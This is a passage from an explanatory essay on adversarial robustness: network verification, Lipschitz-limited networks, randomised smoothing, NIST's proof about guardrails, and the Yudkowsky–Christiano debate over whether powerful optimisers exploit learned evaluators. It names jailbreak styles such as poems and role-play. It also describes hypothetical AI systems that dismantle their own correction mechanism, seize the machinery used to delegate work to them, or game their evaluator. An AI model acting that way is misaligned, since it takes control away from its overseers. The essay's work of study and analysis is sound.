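The best current programs use branch-and-bound, which avoids checking most of the cases. The program first computes linear bounds for the whole set of allowed inputs. If these bounds prove the requirement, the program is done. Otherwise it picks one ReLU, splits the set by the sign of that ReLU's input, and computes tighter bounds for each part. It keeps splitting any part whose bounds do not yet prove the requirement, and stops early if it finds an allowed input that violates it.

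No one knows a fast way to verify every network, because a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. 3-SAT asks for yes-or-no values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or not-b or c". If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) returns 1 when the values break that clause and 0 when they satisfy it. A network can add up one such unit per clause, and the total is 0 only when the values satisfy them all.

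The inputs could also be fractions, so the network needs a second output to rule these out. For an input a between 0 and 1, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, and the second output sums this over all the variables. Some input makes both outputs zero if and only if the formula has a solution. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks. Verification is therefore as hard as 3-SAT in the worst case, though a typical trained network may be much easier to verify.

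The annual VNN-COMP competition measures how well verifiers work in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved.

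A deliberately simple entry that ran PGD and then linear bounds, with no splitting, produced only 544 proofs. This low count makes splitting look somewhat more valuable than it is, because the designers of several benchmarks had already removed the problems that simple bounds could solve.

Most of the networks in the competition are small. The largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. It accounts for only 18 problems, and in some of those the attacker is allowed to change only one pixel. The vision transformers, which are closest in design to language models, have two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters.

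How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it computes its function. One benchmark rewrites existing networks so that more ReLUs can change sign within the budget. The rewritten networks give exactly the same outputs but are harder to verify.

### Networks that can only change slowly

Another approach is to build a network that is easy to certify. A network's Lipschitz constant, L, is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If an attacker moves the input a distance r in the ℓ2 norm, the list of class scores moves by at most Lr, and the gap between any two scores shrinks by at most √2·Lr. So if the highest score exceeds the next by m, the predicted class can't change within a distance of m/(√2·L).

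The same idea works on the small function above. Its first step turns the inputs into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which stretches every distance by exactly √2. The ReLU never increases a distance, and the final subtraction stretches distances by at most another √2, so L is at most 2. At the starting point f is 1, which is 0.3 above the threshold, so f stays above 0.7 within a distance of 0.15. The farthest corner of the allowed square is 0.141 away, so this certifies the function without any splitting.

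The bound is accurate here because the first step stretches all directions equally. Ordinary training produces layers that stretch some directions far more than others, so multiplying each layer's largest stretch together gives a huge overestimate, such as the figure of nearly 800,000 for AlexNet in 2013. Designers of Lipschitz-limited networks instead use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it.

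Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 can reduce it to zero. A Lipschitz-limited network has a certified radius of about 0.24. A model's confidence is therefore a poor guide to its robustness unless something also limits how fast the scores can change.

For years these networks were small because keeping the matrices orthogonal during training took a lot of computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced that computation and trained networks with up to two billion parameters. They also replaced convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with plain shifts of the image. They proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. Certified accuracy kept rising as they widened the networks,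 in line with theorems from the early 2020s that link low Lipschitz constants to model size.

This method is hard to apply to language models. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, multiplies the input by itself, so there is no limit to how fast its output can change. Researchers have built substitutes for attention that do have such a limit, but Brau's group knows of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

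### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any network. It makes a new classifier that runs the original network on many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible ℓ2 guarantee for this method when nothing is known about the network except how often it gives each answer.

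Suppose the network answers A on a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is more than half and the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate. An attacker then moves x by a distance r. The smoothed classifier still returns A if A keeps more than half of the votes, so the task is to find, among all networks with the same p and σ, the one for which A loses the most votes.

The worst case is a network that divides the input space with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. All the noise that matters is then along one line. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For A to have a share p at the start, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the attacker moves a distance r towards it, the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, and the share of votes for A is

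Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

This is more than one half as long as the quantity in brackets is positive, which gives the certified radius:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16. If an attacker moves the input by 1.0, A still gets at least Φ(0.326), or about 63%, of the votes.

In practice nobody knows p exactly, so the program estimates it from samples. Even if all n samples agree, it can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 samples this bound is 0.99993, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.9. No input can get a larger certificate, however robust the classifier is. A million samples would raise the limit only to about 2.2.

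The limit causes a sudden drop in published results. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that the SmoothMix method, with σ = 0.25, certifies 96.9% of MNIST digits at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1.

More noise permits larger certificates but lowers accuracy because it hides the picture. Certification is also slow, and in 2019 it took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. Newer versions lose less accuracy because they remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying the picture. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this with an existing classifier that had never been trained for robustness.

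Smoothing can make a robust classifier out of a fragile one by taking a vote among the network's answers to many noisy copies of the input. This prevents a narrow region of wrong answers from deciding the result. The guarantee applies only to the vote, and the original network keeps all its adversarial examples. Each certificate requires running the network thousands of times.

### How much researchers can certify

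The table gives some of the best certified results, as percentages of test images. The ℓ∞ figures come from Ladner and colleagues.

| Images | Budget | Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Branch-and-bound, 2026 | 83.5 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Branch-and-bound, 2026 | 57.2 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
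| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Smoothing, 2019 | 57 | 37 |

For ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy measured under attack is about 74%, more than twice the certified accuracy of 35.5%. The 74% is an upper limit on the robust accuracy of a network that nobody can verify, while the 35.5% is a lower limit for a different network, which researchers trained partly on interval bounds to make it easier to verify.

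Weak proofs account for very little of this gap. The verifier ran out of time on only 134 of the 10,000 test images for the certified network, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. Most of the gap comes from training the network to be verifiable, which leaves it misclassifying 43% of unaltered images. Weak proofs matter more at 2/255, where the verifier timed out on 6.6% of the images even with 1,000 seconds per image.

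On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing did better in 2019 than the largest Lipschitz-limited network did in 2026. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Cohen's group tested 500 images and each of its certificates has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues consider even that risk too high for security-critical uses. Their own certificates are deterministic and need a single run of the network.

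The ImageNet budgets are also smaller than they look. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 1 evenly over all 150,528 values in a photograph, each value changes by only two thirds of a step on the 255-step scale. The 2014 attack on GoogLeNet changed every value by roughly one full step, which is an ℓ2 change of about 1.5 and exceeds every ImageNet budget in the table. At radius 3, Cohen's group could certify only 12% of images.

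### What a certificate leaves out

Like an attack-based score, a certificate covers only the kinds and sizes of change it was computed for, which are set out in its specification. Researchers can write specifications for other changes, and VNN-COMP includes some for small camera movements, but each one has to define the allowed changes mathematically.

The specification may also fail to capture what people want. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, and a wrong answer can be as stable as a right one. Certified accuracy deals with this by counting only images with known labels, but a new image given to a deployed model has no label to check. If a classifier confidently labels a picture of static a cheetah, a certificate may guarantee that it will give all similar static the same label.

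Proofs about the neighbourhoods of 10,000 photographs barely limit an unrestricted search, because they don't cover the rest of the input space, where the fooling images of 2014 lie. Verifiers can cover a whole input space when it is small enough and someone can specify the right output. One VNN-COMP benchmark requires safety properties to hold in every state of a simulated control system, with two to six inputs and a few thousand parameters. For photographs or text, nobody has a formula that gives the right answer for every possible input, so there is no comparable property to prove.

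Software errors can also make certificates wrong. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Some programs estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau's group describes a test in which one published certifier declared a model robust on 98.42% of MNIST digits at radius 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a right one, and even the winning program had one result marked incorrect.

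### Estimating rare failures

When a proof is infeasible, a weaker option is to estimate how often a model fails. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has worked on such estimates since 2024. Random testing is of little use for very rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in a million tests.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways to estimate how often a small transformer's top choice for the next word would be a particular rare one, given inputs drawn from a specified distribution. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, samples them more often, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs, fits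 a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would give the rare output. Both methods were more accurate than random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

Importance sampling can miss failures just as an attack can, because a failure that the search never comes near adds nothing to the estimate. Extrapolation could in principle detect a risk without finding an example, but only if the fitted distribution is accurate far from the data. Some VNN-COMP entries also offer statistical guarantees when exact proofs take too long.

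Even a perfect estimate of the probability of failure would be weaker than a certificate, because it applies to inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and an optimiser does not draw its inputs from that distribution. If one input in a trillion makes a model fail, ordinary users may never come across it, but an attacker with a good gradient may find it in 20 steps. Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to minimise the estimated probability of failure, which they describe as a generalisation of adversarial training.

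### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are filters and rules that stop an AI system from answering harmful requests. The proof, by NIST scientist Vassilev (2025) in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's theorem that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. If the result is as broad as the announcement suggests, robustness is impossible for any AI system, however people build it.

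Vassilev assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy blocks some prompts. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one gives a longer prompt that is just as unacceptable. The guardrail is a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. The theorem is that for every checker there is some true statement for which it will accept no proof.

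The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. Suppose the checker accepted a proof of it for some x. A program could then go through all pairs of blocked prompts and proofs in order, stop at the first pair the checker accepts, and output that prompt. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes up about log₂ n bits (20 bits for n = 1,000,000). When n is large enough, the program is far shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement proved about the prompt it outputs. So for such n, the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any blocked prompt.

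This is a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, applied to prompts. The fact that the checker cannot prove is about the length of computer programs. The argument doesn't depend on whether x is harmful or whether a filter would let it through. Vassilev defines x as a prompt that the policy already blocks.

The theorem doesn't prove the announcement's conclusion that every useful system has a prompt that defeats it, though the conclusion may well be true. The theorem applies even to a filter that rejects every prompt, and no attack can get past that filter. Proving the conclusion would also require showing that no filter can accept a wide range of ordinary language and still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Vassilev gives evidence for this, such as attacks that hide a request in a poem, a role-play or a picture made of text characters.

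Vassilev also states a version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table could in principle list the right decision for each one, but it would be too large to build in practice.

The proof doesn't rely on any property of neural networks or gradient descent. It applies equally to a hand-written filter, so it can't show that learned functions are especially fragile. It also doesn't conflict with verifiers' certificates, since branch-and-bound can settle any question about a ReLU network and a fixed budget, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails, and plan for quick recovery. The long record of broken defences supports that advice better than the theorem does.

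## 2018 onward: the claim that gradient descent leaves inputs a powerful optimiser can exploit

In 2018 Alex Zhu published an FAQ about Paul Christiano's plan for building safe AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky posted a comment in reply. One of his two main objections was that training by gradient descent produces a function that mostly achieves its goal but has "weird squiggles", places where it departs from what its makers intended, and that a powerful optimiser will find them. Yudkowsky's claim is about functions learned by gradient descent, whereas Vassilev's theorem applies to every filter, however it is built. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack Davis quotes both sides and thinks that views about the long-term future of intelligent life may depend on this point.

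Christiano's plan builds a powerful assistant in stages. People start with a weak model they can trust. Many copies of it work together as a slower but more capable overseer, which trains a new, faster model, and the cycle repeats. Every stage relies on training to pass on a standard of behaviour, including a readiness to ask when unsure and accept correction. Yudkowsky thought a model able to align its successors would already have to be very capable, so squiggles would cause trouble from the first stage. He pointed to generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. If it were easy to reproduce a target exactly, he argued, these networks would have worked at the first attempt and been stable within six months.

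### Four claims in one comment

The comment runs together four claims that could be true or false separately:

1. The learned function departs from the intended one on inputs that were not in the training data but look typical of it.
2. A powerful intelligence can find those inputs.
3. "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power", at least not with any amount that the universe could supply.
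4. A capable system applies this pressure to itself, because "any output that accomplishes the goal is weird compared to a random output".

By 2018 researchers agreed that ordinary image classifiers have adversarial examples and that attackers can find them. But a function can have errors that no search would reach, for example if it is wrong about a single image and no gradient leads there. Errors that attackers find easily in today's models might also be absent from larger ones.

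It is also unclear whether the inputs are supposed to look typical to a person or only to score as typical under the network. A photograph with faint noise added still looks ordinary to a person, whereas the static that a 2014 network classified as a digit with 99.99% confidence is typical only by the network's scoring. Later versions of the argument are closer to the static case, and training against small perturbations does little to prevent it.

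A numerical example shows how a system can attack itself. Suppose a planner scores plans with a learned evaluator that is correct on 99.9999% of plans but badly overrates the other one in a million. If the planner carries out a random plan, it goes wrong one time in a million. If it compares ten million random plans and carries out the one with the highest score, the chance that they include at least one overrated plan is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷), or about 99.995%. If overrated plans score higher than every sound plan, the planner will almost always choose a bad one, even with no outside attacker.

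Yudkowsky also did not expect Ian Goodfellow, who led the 2014 work on the linear explanation, to have a competitive form of supervised learning without findable squiggles by the time anyone was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with machine learning. He would still have recommended giving Goodfellow a billion dollars to try. Several companies are now trying to build AGI, and the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers still get about a quarter of test images wrong under attack, so the prediction has held for image classifiers. It is a weaker claim than the one about computing power, though, since it could hold even if a suitable method exists that nobody has found yet.

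### Christiano's replies

Christiano answered that he didn't really know what "squiggles" meant. Any model can do badly on data unlike its training data, and he thought the harder problem was elsewhere.

Christiano's best guess about adversarial examples was that a network must be larger to classify every perturbed photograph correctly than to get most of them right, and that a larger network needs more data. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. Mądry's group had already found that their smallest networks could not learn to resist PGD while larger ones could. That fits Christiano's guess but leaves open how much capacity is enough. He would be right in practice if ten times as much were enough, but Yudkowsky would be right if it took more than anyone could ever build.

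Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was picturing a model trained on normal inputs and then given strange ones that powerful optimisation had produced. He agreed that nobody should expect this to go well. But developers can train the model on the strange inputs that the system actually generates, and keep doing so as those inputs change.

Christiano supported this with an idea from online learning, the theory of models that learn from cases one at a time. A model's regret is its total loss minus that of the best model in some comparison class. Suppose a theorem limits regret after T cases to C√T. The average excess loss per case is then at most C/√T, which shrinks towards zero even if an opponent chooses the cases. With C = 10, the model makes at most 1,000 excess errors in its first 10,000 cases, or 10%, and at most 10,000 in its first million, or 1%. He believed the evidence so far was consistent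 with gradient descent behaving in practice as if such a bound held.

A bound on total errors doesn't limit when they happen. Another participant pointed out that if a model finishes training 1,000 errors below its bound, it could get its first 1,000 decisions after release wrong without exceeding the bound. Christiano accepted this. Using up all the regret during training would require finding every possible mistake, which he called extremely infeasible. He added that every machine-learning system has this problem, so competitors would face it too.

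Retraining therefore can't deal with a mistake that nobody can correct afterwards. Christiano's example was a model that fails by deciding to dismantle the mechanism meant to correct it. He later said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people who have handed their work to 100 billion AI "employees" may find that the AIs have seized the machinery for delegating it to someone else.

His answer was to aim for less than exact agreement with human judgement. He hoped for a model that never fails catastrophically, meaning in a way that people could never recover from, even if it happened in the lab. A classifier that has to label every photograph as people would must follow a complicated boundary, but a model can leave a very wide margin around catastrophic failures. For example, it can refuse anything that comes close to disabling its own oversight, though it will sometimes refuse harmless actions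 too. This requires that leaving the margin doesn't make the main task much harder, and that training can distinguish a model that leaves the margin from one that would fail in some rare case.

Another commenter objected that nobody can separate avoiding catastrophe from the rest of a large task. The FAQ had suggested that AI assistants might help to prevent nuclear war. Such a project consists of many decisions. If three models each err independently on 10% of them, a majority vote errs on only 2.8%. But if all three share a mistaken picture of the world, they err together and the vote errs on 10%. The commenter expected shared errors to be more likely. Recognising a disastrous step in a negotiation also takes much the same understanding as negotiating well, so a simple, wide margin is hard to define.

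*Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022) discusses an attempt by Ziegler's group at Redwood Research to train language models to something like this standard. No computer program could decide what counted as a failure in their task, so the group relied on human labels and looked for ways to need fewer of them.

### From average performance to a guarantee

Christiano still needed a way to find a rare catastrophic failure before it happened. He proposed training a tester to find inputs on which the model behaves badly. The tester can fail on 10% of its attempts because it can try again, whereas a model that fails catastrophically on 10% of inputs is useless. Ordinary training improves average performance, which is enough for the tester. Christiano called this step "magic" because a tester that is good on average could support a guarantee about the model's worst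 case.

One participant replied that a tester could do well on average across many models and still fail on the one that matters, and that repeated attempts would then all fail for the same reason. Christiano answered that about half of the tester's training tasks would be checks of the current model, so a tester that kept failing at those could not have a good average. His answer still depends on the task being easy enough for some learnable model to do. Christiano said that if nobody could train such a tester, his approach would fail anyway.

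The tester also has to find a dangerous input before the model encounters one in real use. Christiano suggested giving the tester advantages that wouldn't exist in any real situation. The tester could set the model's internal activations directly, run gradient descent through the model, or use interpretability tools. It could also search for something easier to find, such as any input on which the model considers doing something even slightly suspicious.

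The history of image classifiers partly supports this, since attackers with full access to a network do find failures that ordinary tests miss. But all thirteen defences that Tramèr's group broke had passed their designers' own tests. People who are motivated to find failures can therefore still miss them, and Christiano's scheme depends on the better testers coming first.

### The argument from generated faces

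Early writers on AI risk warned that giving an AI human values with a single element missing could be disastrous. An AI that valued experience but had nothing like boredom might fill the universe with copies of one perfect moment. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, responded with the example of generated faces, which Davis summarises. A programmer writing rules for drawing a face might forget the nostrils, but an image generator trained on photographs includes them. Perhaps networks could learn human values from examples in the same way.

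Critics replied that a generator draws samples from the distribution it has learned, nearly all of which are typical, whereas a planner searches for whatever its evaluator scores highest. The equivalent test would be to search for the image that a face classifier rates as most face-like. Judging by the fooling images of 2014, that image probably wouldn't be a face.

The most probable output is a poor substitute for an excellent one. Setting a face generator's random inputs to zero, which picks the centre of its distribution, gives a normal face, but the most probable essay would be a single word, or the same word repeated. Anyone who wants an excellent essay needs a standard of quality that stays accurate for essays unlike those it was built from.

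Supporters of the analogy answered that a planner doesn't have to maximise the evaluator's score. It could sample from a model of plausible plans and favour those that the evaluator scores highly, much as image generators do when they follow a caption. For example, it could multiply each plan's ordinary probability by e^(s/β), where s is the plan's score and a larger β gives the score less influence. Suppose that sound plans score 10 and that one plan in a trillion is bad but mistakenly scores 50. With β = 5, bad plans make up about three billionths of the total. With β = 1, they make up more than 99.999%. Bad and sound plans are equally likely at a β of about 1.45. Staying close to typical plans therefore protects the evaluator only under mild optimisation pressure.

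This protection has a drawback, because a task that nobody has managed before may need a plan unlike any earlier one. As a test, one critic proposed training an image generator on every kind of picture except faces, then using a classifier to steer it towards faces. The critic predicted that good faces would be difficult or impossible to get and the results would be nightmarish.

A reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* made a similar point about a video game in which pressing buttons at random beats the first boss once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Someone who knew the full distribution of attempts could play well by sampling from the winning ones. But a million recorded attempts would almost certainly contain no win, so a model fitted to them would have no examples of winning. Another reader answered that image generators already produce scenes that can't have been in their training data. Those scenes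 show that the generators combine familiar elements well, but the game requires more than that.

Grace's argument is good evidence against the old worry that learning will leave out something important, but it doesn't show that a learned evaluator stays accurate when a planner searches for the highest-scoring input.

### Whether a planner attacks its own evaluator

This matters for a well-meaning AI only if the AI searches in a way that exploits its own evaluator. *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to Be Adversarially Robust?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, began with a user who doubted that they do. The user wrote that ChatGPT needs to withstand attacks because some of its 100 million users try to break it, but that if a system is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a massive mistake elsewhere.

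A participant called DaemonicSigil replied that the attacker is the system's own planner. Suppose an agent has three networks, one to predict what will happen, one to suggest actions and one to estimate how good an outcome is. It picks actions by tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and chooses the one with the best estimated outcome. If the estimate is far too high for some strange outcome, the search will tend to find that outcome because it selects for high estimates, so no malice is required. DaemonicSigil could not think of any realistic design for a strong reinforcement-learning agent that would avoid this problem.

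Another participant, cfoster0, disagreed, arguing that an agent that wants diamonds tries to get diamonds, not a high output from its value function. To test this, the two imagined "Liemonds", objects that the agent's value function mistakes for diamonds and that are much easier to mass-produce. According to cfoster0, training would have rewarded thoughts about geology and jewellery shops, which lead to diamonds, but not looking for flaws in the agent's own concept of a diamond, so the agent would have no reason to come up with Liemonds. Similarly, a sensible person who wants a good plan doesn't pay someone to write the most convincing plan possible, because such a plan would exploit the reader's weaknesses.

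DaemonicSigil answered that an agent at least as clever as a person would think of Liemonds anyway. For example, someone who wants to save lives may think of uploading people into a computer simulation. Evolution never selected for this, and the uploaded people would have no genes, but the idea follows naturally from the person's values. Restricting what the planner can think about might hide most of the flaws from the planner, but it would still be searching for the rest.

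By the end, both accepted that an agent that uses tree search to maximise its value function is optimising that function. They disagreed about whether capable systems have to work this way, which is a question about how people build and train them. Like the evaluator, a learned habit of avoiding suspicious plans would have to keep working in new situations.

Even if cfoster0 is right about how agents think, training may still search for flaws. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR.AI, identifies helper models, such as a model that scores another's outputs during training, as the main concern. If the main system learns whatever raises the score the helper gives it, the helper's flaws can shape what the main system learns. By contrast, a main system with good aims that can be fooled is not necessarily dangerous. DaemonicSigil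 exempted language models from the argument because they only predicted text. Developers now routinely train them by reinforcement learning and run them as agents, so the exemption covers much less.

Outside attackers remain a separate reason to want robustness. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini observes that language models look aligned in ordinary use, but people want them to be aligned in the worst case. The essay *The Hammer and the Nuke* combines the two concerns by describing alignment as a robustness problem in which the AGI is the attacker.

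### Davis's dialogue and essay

In Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a pessimist called Doomimir repeats the claim about squiggles. He argues that messy tasks have no unique solution, so whatever gradient descent finds will have strange errors, which will kill people once a powerful AGI optimises over them. Simplicia, an optimist, replies that whether the solutions are accidental and brittle is an empirical question, and offers evidence that they are not.

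Her first example is a small network trained to add numbers on a clock face. It learns to place the numbers on a circle and uses trigonometry to get the right answer, including for sums it hasn't seen. She also compares two sets of word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, which different programs produced from different texts. The two sets look unrelated, but they look very much alike when each word is described by its similarity to a shared set of anchor words.

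This is evidence against the idea that each training run finds its own accidental solution. But two networks can agree and both be wrong, as the transfer of adversarial examples between networks shows.

Simplicia also mentions that a digit classifier can still learn well from data with twenty wrong labels for every right one, so biased human ratings might do only modest harm. The result holds only while the right label is more common than any single wrong one, and consistently biased ratings could violate that condition.

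An agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a game level learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the researchers moved the coin. Simplicia says that this is easy to understand and that varying the coin's position in a couple of per cent of training runs fixes it. Doomimir's best reply is to ask whether she could have predicted that failure. He argues that people would have to predict such failures in a sufficiently powerful system, because a mistake could be irrecoverable. Christiano had also seen this problem as the hard part.

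About two months later, *Ironing Out the Squiggles* took a more hopeful view. Davis describes a robust classifier as one that draws the boundaries between classes where a person would. When an attacker has to make large changes to fool Mądry's digit classifier, the changes start to make sense. For example, the attacker removes part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7. Davis was also impressed by experiments in which images that fooled robust networks changed people's judgements too. He cautiously concluded that better methods and perhaps more computing power might remove the squiggles.

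Wei Dai, who had long discussed Christiano's plan with him, raised two objections in the comments. The first was that adversarial training requires specifying what the attacker may do. For an image, the specification can be a small limit on the perturbation. If the attacker is a superintelligence searching for the future that scores highest on its own evaluator, the specification may have to allow anything.

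Adversarial training also needs correct labels. Image researchers avoid collecting new ones by assuming that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Developers have no similar rule for judging whether a radically new future is good. They could ask people, but current methods need a great many answers. People may also have adversarial examples of their own, and the experiments that encouraged Davis are part of the evidence for this. Wei Dai also worried that if networks need ten more years of research before they see as people do, that may be too late for the first AI systems that transform the world.

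Another commenter questioned whether there are smooth boundaries to learn. A tiny change to a business plan can determine whether the company succeeds, they argued, so the true boundary between good and bad plans may be endlessly complicated. If so, no practical classifier could be robust, and gradient descent would not be the cause. Others disagreed, arguing that a complicated boundary can still be learnable.

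Shanghai AI Lab's position paper *Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World* (2025) combines the two sides' concerns. It argues that patching known failures is not enough when the risks are irreversible, and proposes a continual contest in which an attacker probes for weaknesses and a verifier turns the results into guidance for safety training. This resembles Christiano's retraining combined with his tester and has the same limit, because it can only learn from failures that the attacker finds while people can still undo them.

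### What each view predicts

No experiment can settle the claim about computing power as Yudkowsky stated it. A successful attack leaves open whether a larger model would have resisted, and a failed attack leaves open whether a stronger one would have worked. What researchers can measure is the trend, especially whether finding a failure becomes more expensive faster than preventing one does. Neither man wrote out a full list of predictions, but their arguments imply different results:

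| Test | If Yudkowsky is right | If Christiano is right |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models, more data and more adversarial training | Robust accuracy levels off well below ordinary accuracy | The gap keeps closing at an affordable cost |
| Retraining on the inputs that broke a system | A new search of similar strength finds new failures | Failures become rarer and harder to find |
| Stronger optimisation of a learned score | Real quality eventually falls while the score rises, and updating the score only delays this | Real quality keeps rising if developers keep updating the score |
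| Training only against catastrophic failures | Rare failures remain and a capable system runs into them | A wide margin removes them with little loss of usefulness |

A reader of the dialogue offered to bet money on a narrower claim, that images could be altered to fool one classifier while a second classifier still got them right and people saw no difference. The 2013 experiments suggest that the reader would probably win, at least for small changes to digits, because most examples that fooled one network did not fool networks trained on the other half of the data. Some of a network's weaknesses must therefore be specific to it, even though others are shared.

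## 2018 onward: explanations from geometry, data and superposition

A full explanation of adversarial examples has to cover those that fool many networks and those that fool only one. It also has to show where the weakness comes from, because that determines what could remove it. Better training might remove a weakness that arose by accident during training, but one that follows from the data or the number of dimensions would affect any learner, including one that doesn't use gradient descent.

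Since 2018, researchers have developed three explanations for adversarial examples besides the linear one of 2014. One is based on the geometry of high-dimensional space, where even very rare errors can lie close to most points. Another is that networks learn real but fragile patterns in the data. The newest is superposition, in which networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

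### Rare errors in high-dimensional space

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. Moving a point around its own sphere never changes the right answer, so any wrong answer an attacker reaches this way is a real error.

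A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. A PGD attack that returned the point to its sphere after each step still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Errors can be this rare and this close because of concentration of measure. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere lies near any equator you choose. On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. For large n, any one coordinate of a random point is approximately Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. For n = 500, the standard deviation is 0.045, so 99.7% of the sphere lies within about 0.13 of the equator.

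Now suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the sphere wrong. By a theorem from geometry, the way to keep these errors as far as possible from typical points is to gather them in a single cap around the north pole. The cap has to contain a share μ of the sphere, so its edge is at the height that a random point exceeds with probability μ:

height = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

For an error rate of one in a million and n = 500, this is 4.75/22.4, or 0.21. A typical point is near the equator, so it is about 0.21 from the nearest error. Any other arrangement with the same error rate brings the errors closer on average. In two dimensions, by contrast, a random point on a circle is on average 1.27 away from an arc that covers a millionth of the circle.

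Lowering the error rate increases the distance very slowly. At one error in a billion it is 0.27, and doubling the original 0.21 would take an error rate of about one in 10²¹. Gilmer's group trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Wherever they could measure both the error rate and the average distance to an error, the distance was close to the largest possible for that error rate, so the errors were not in especially bad places.

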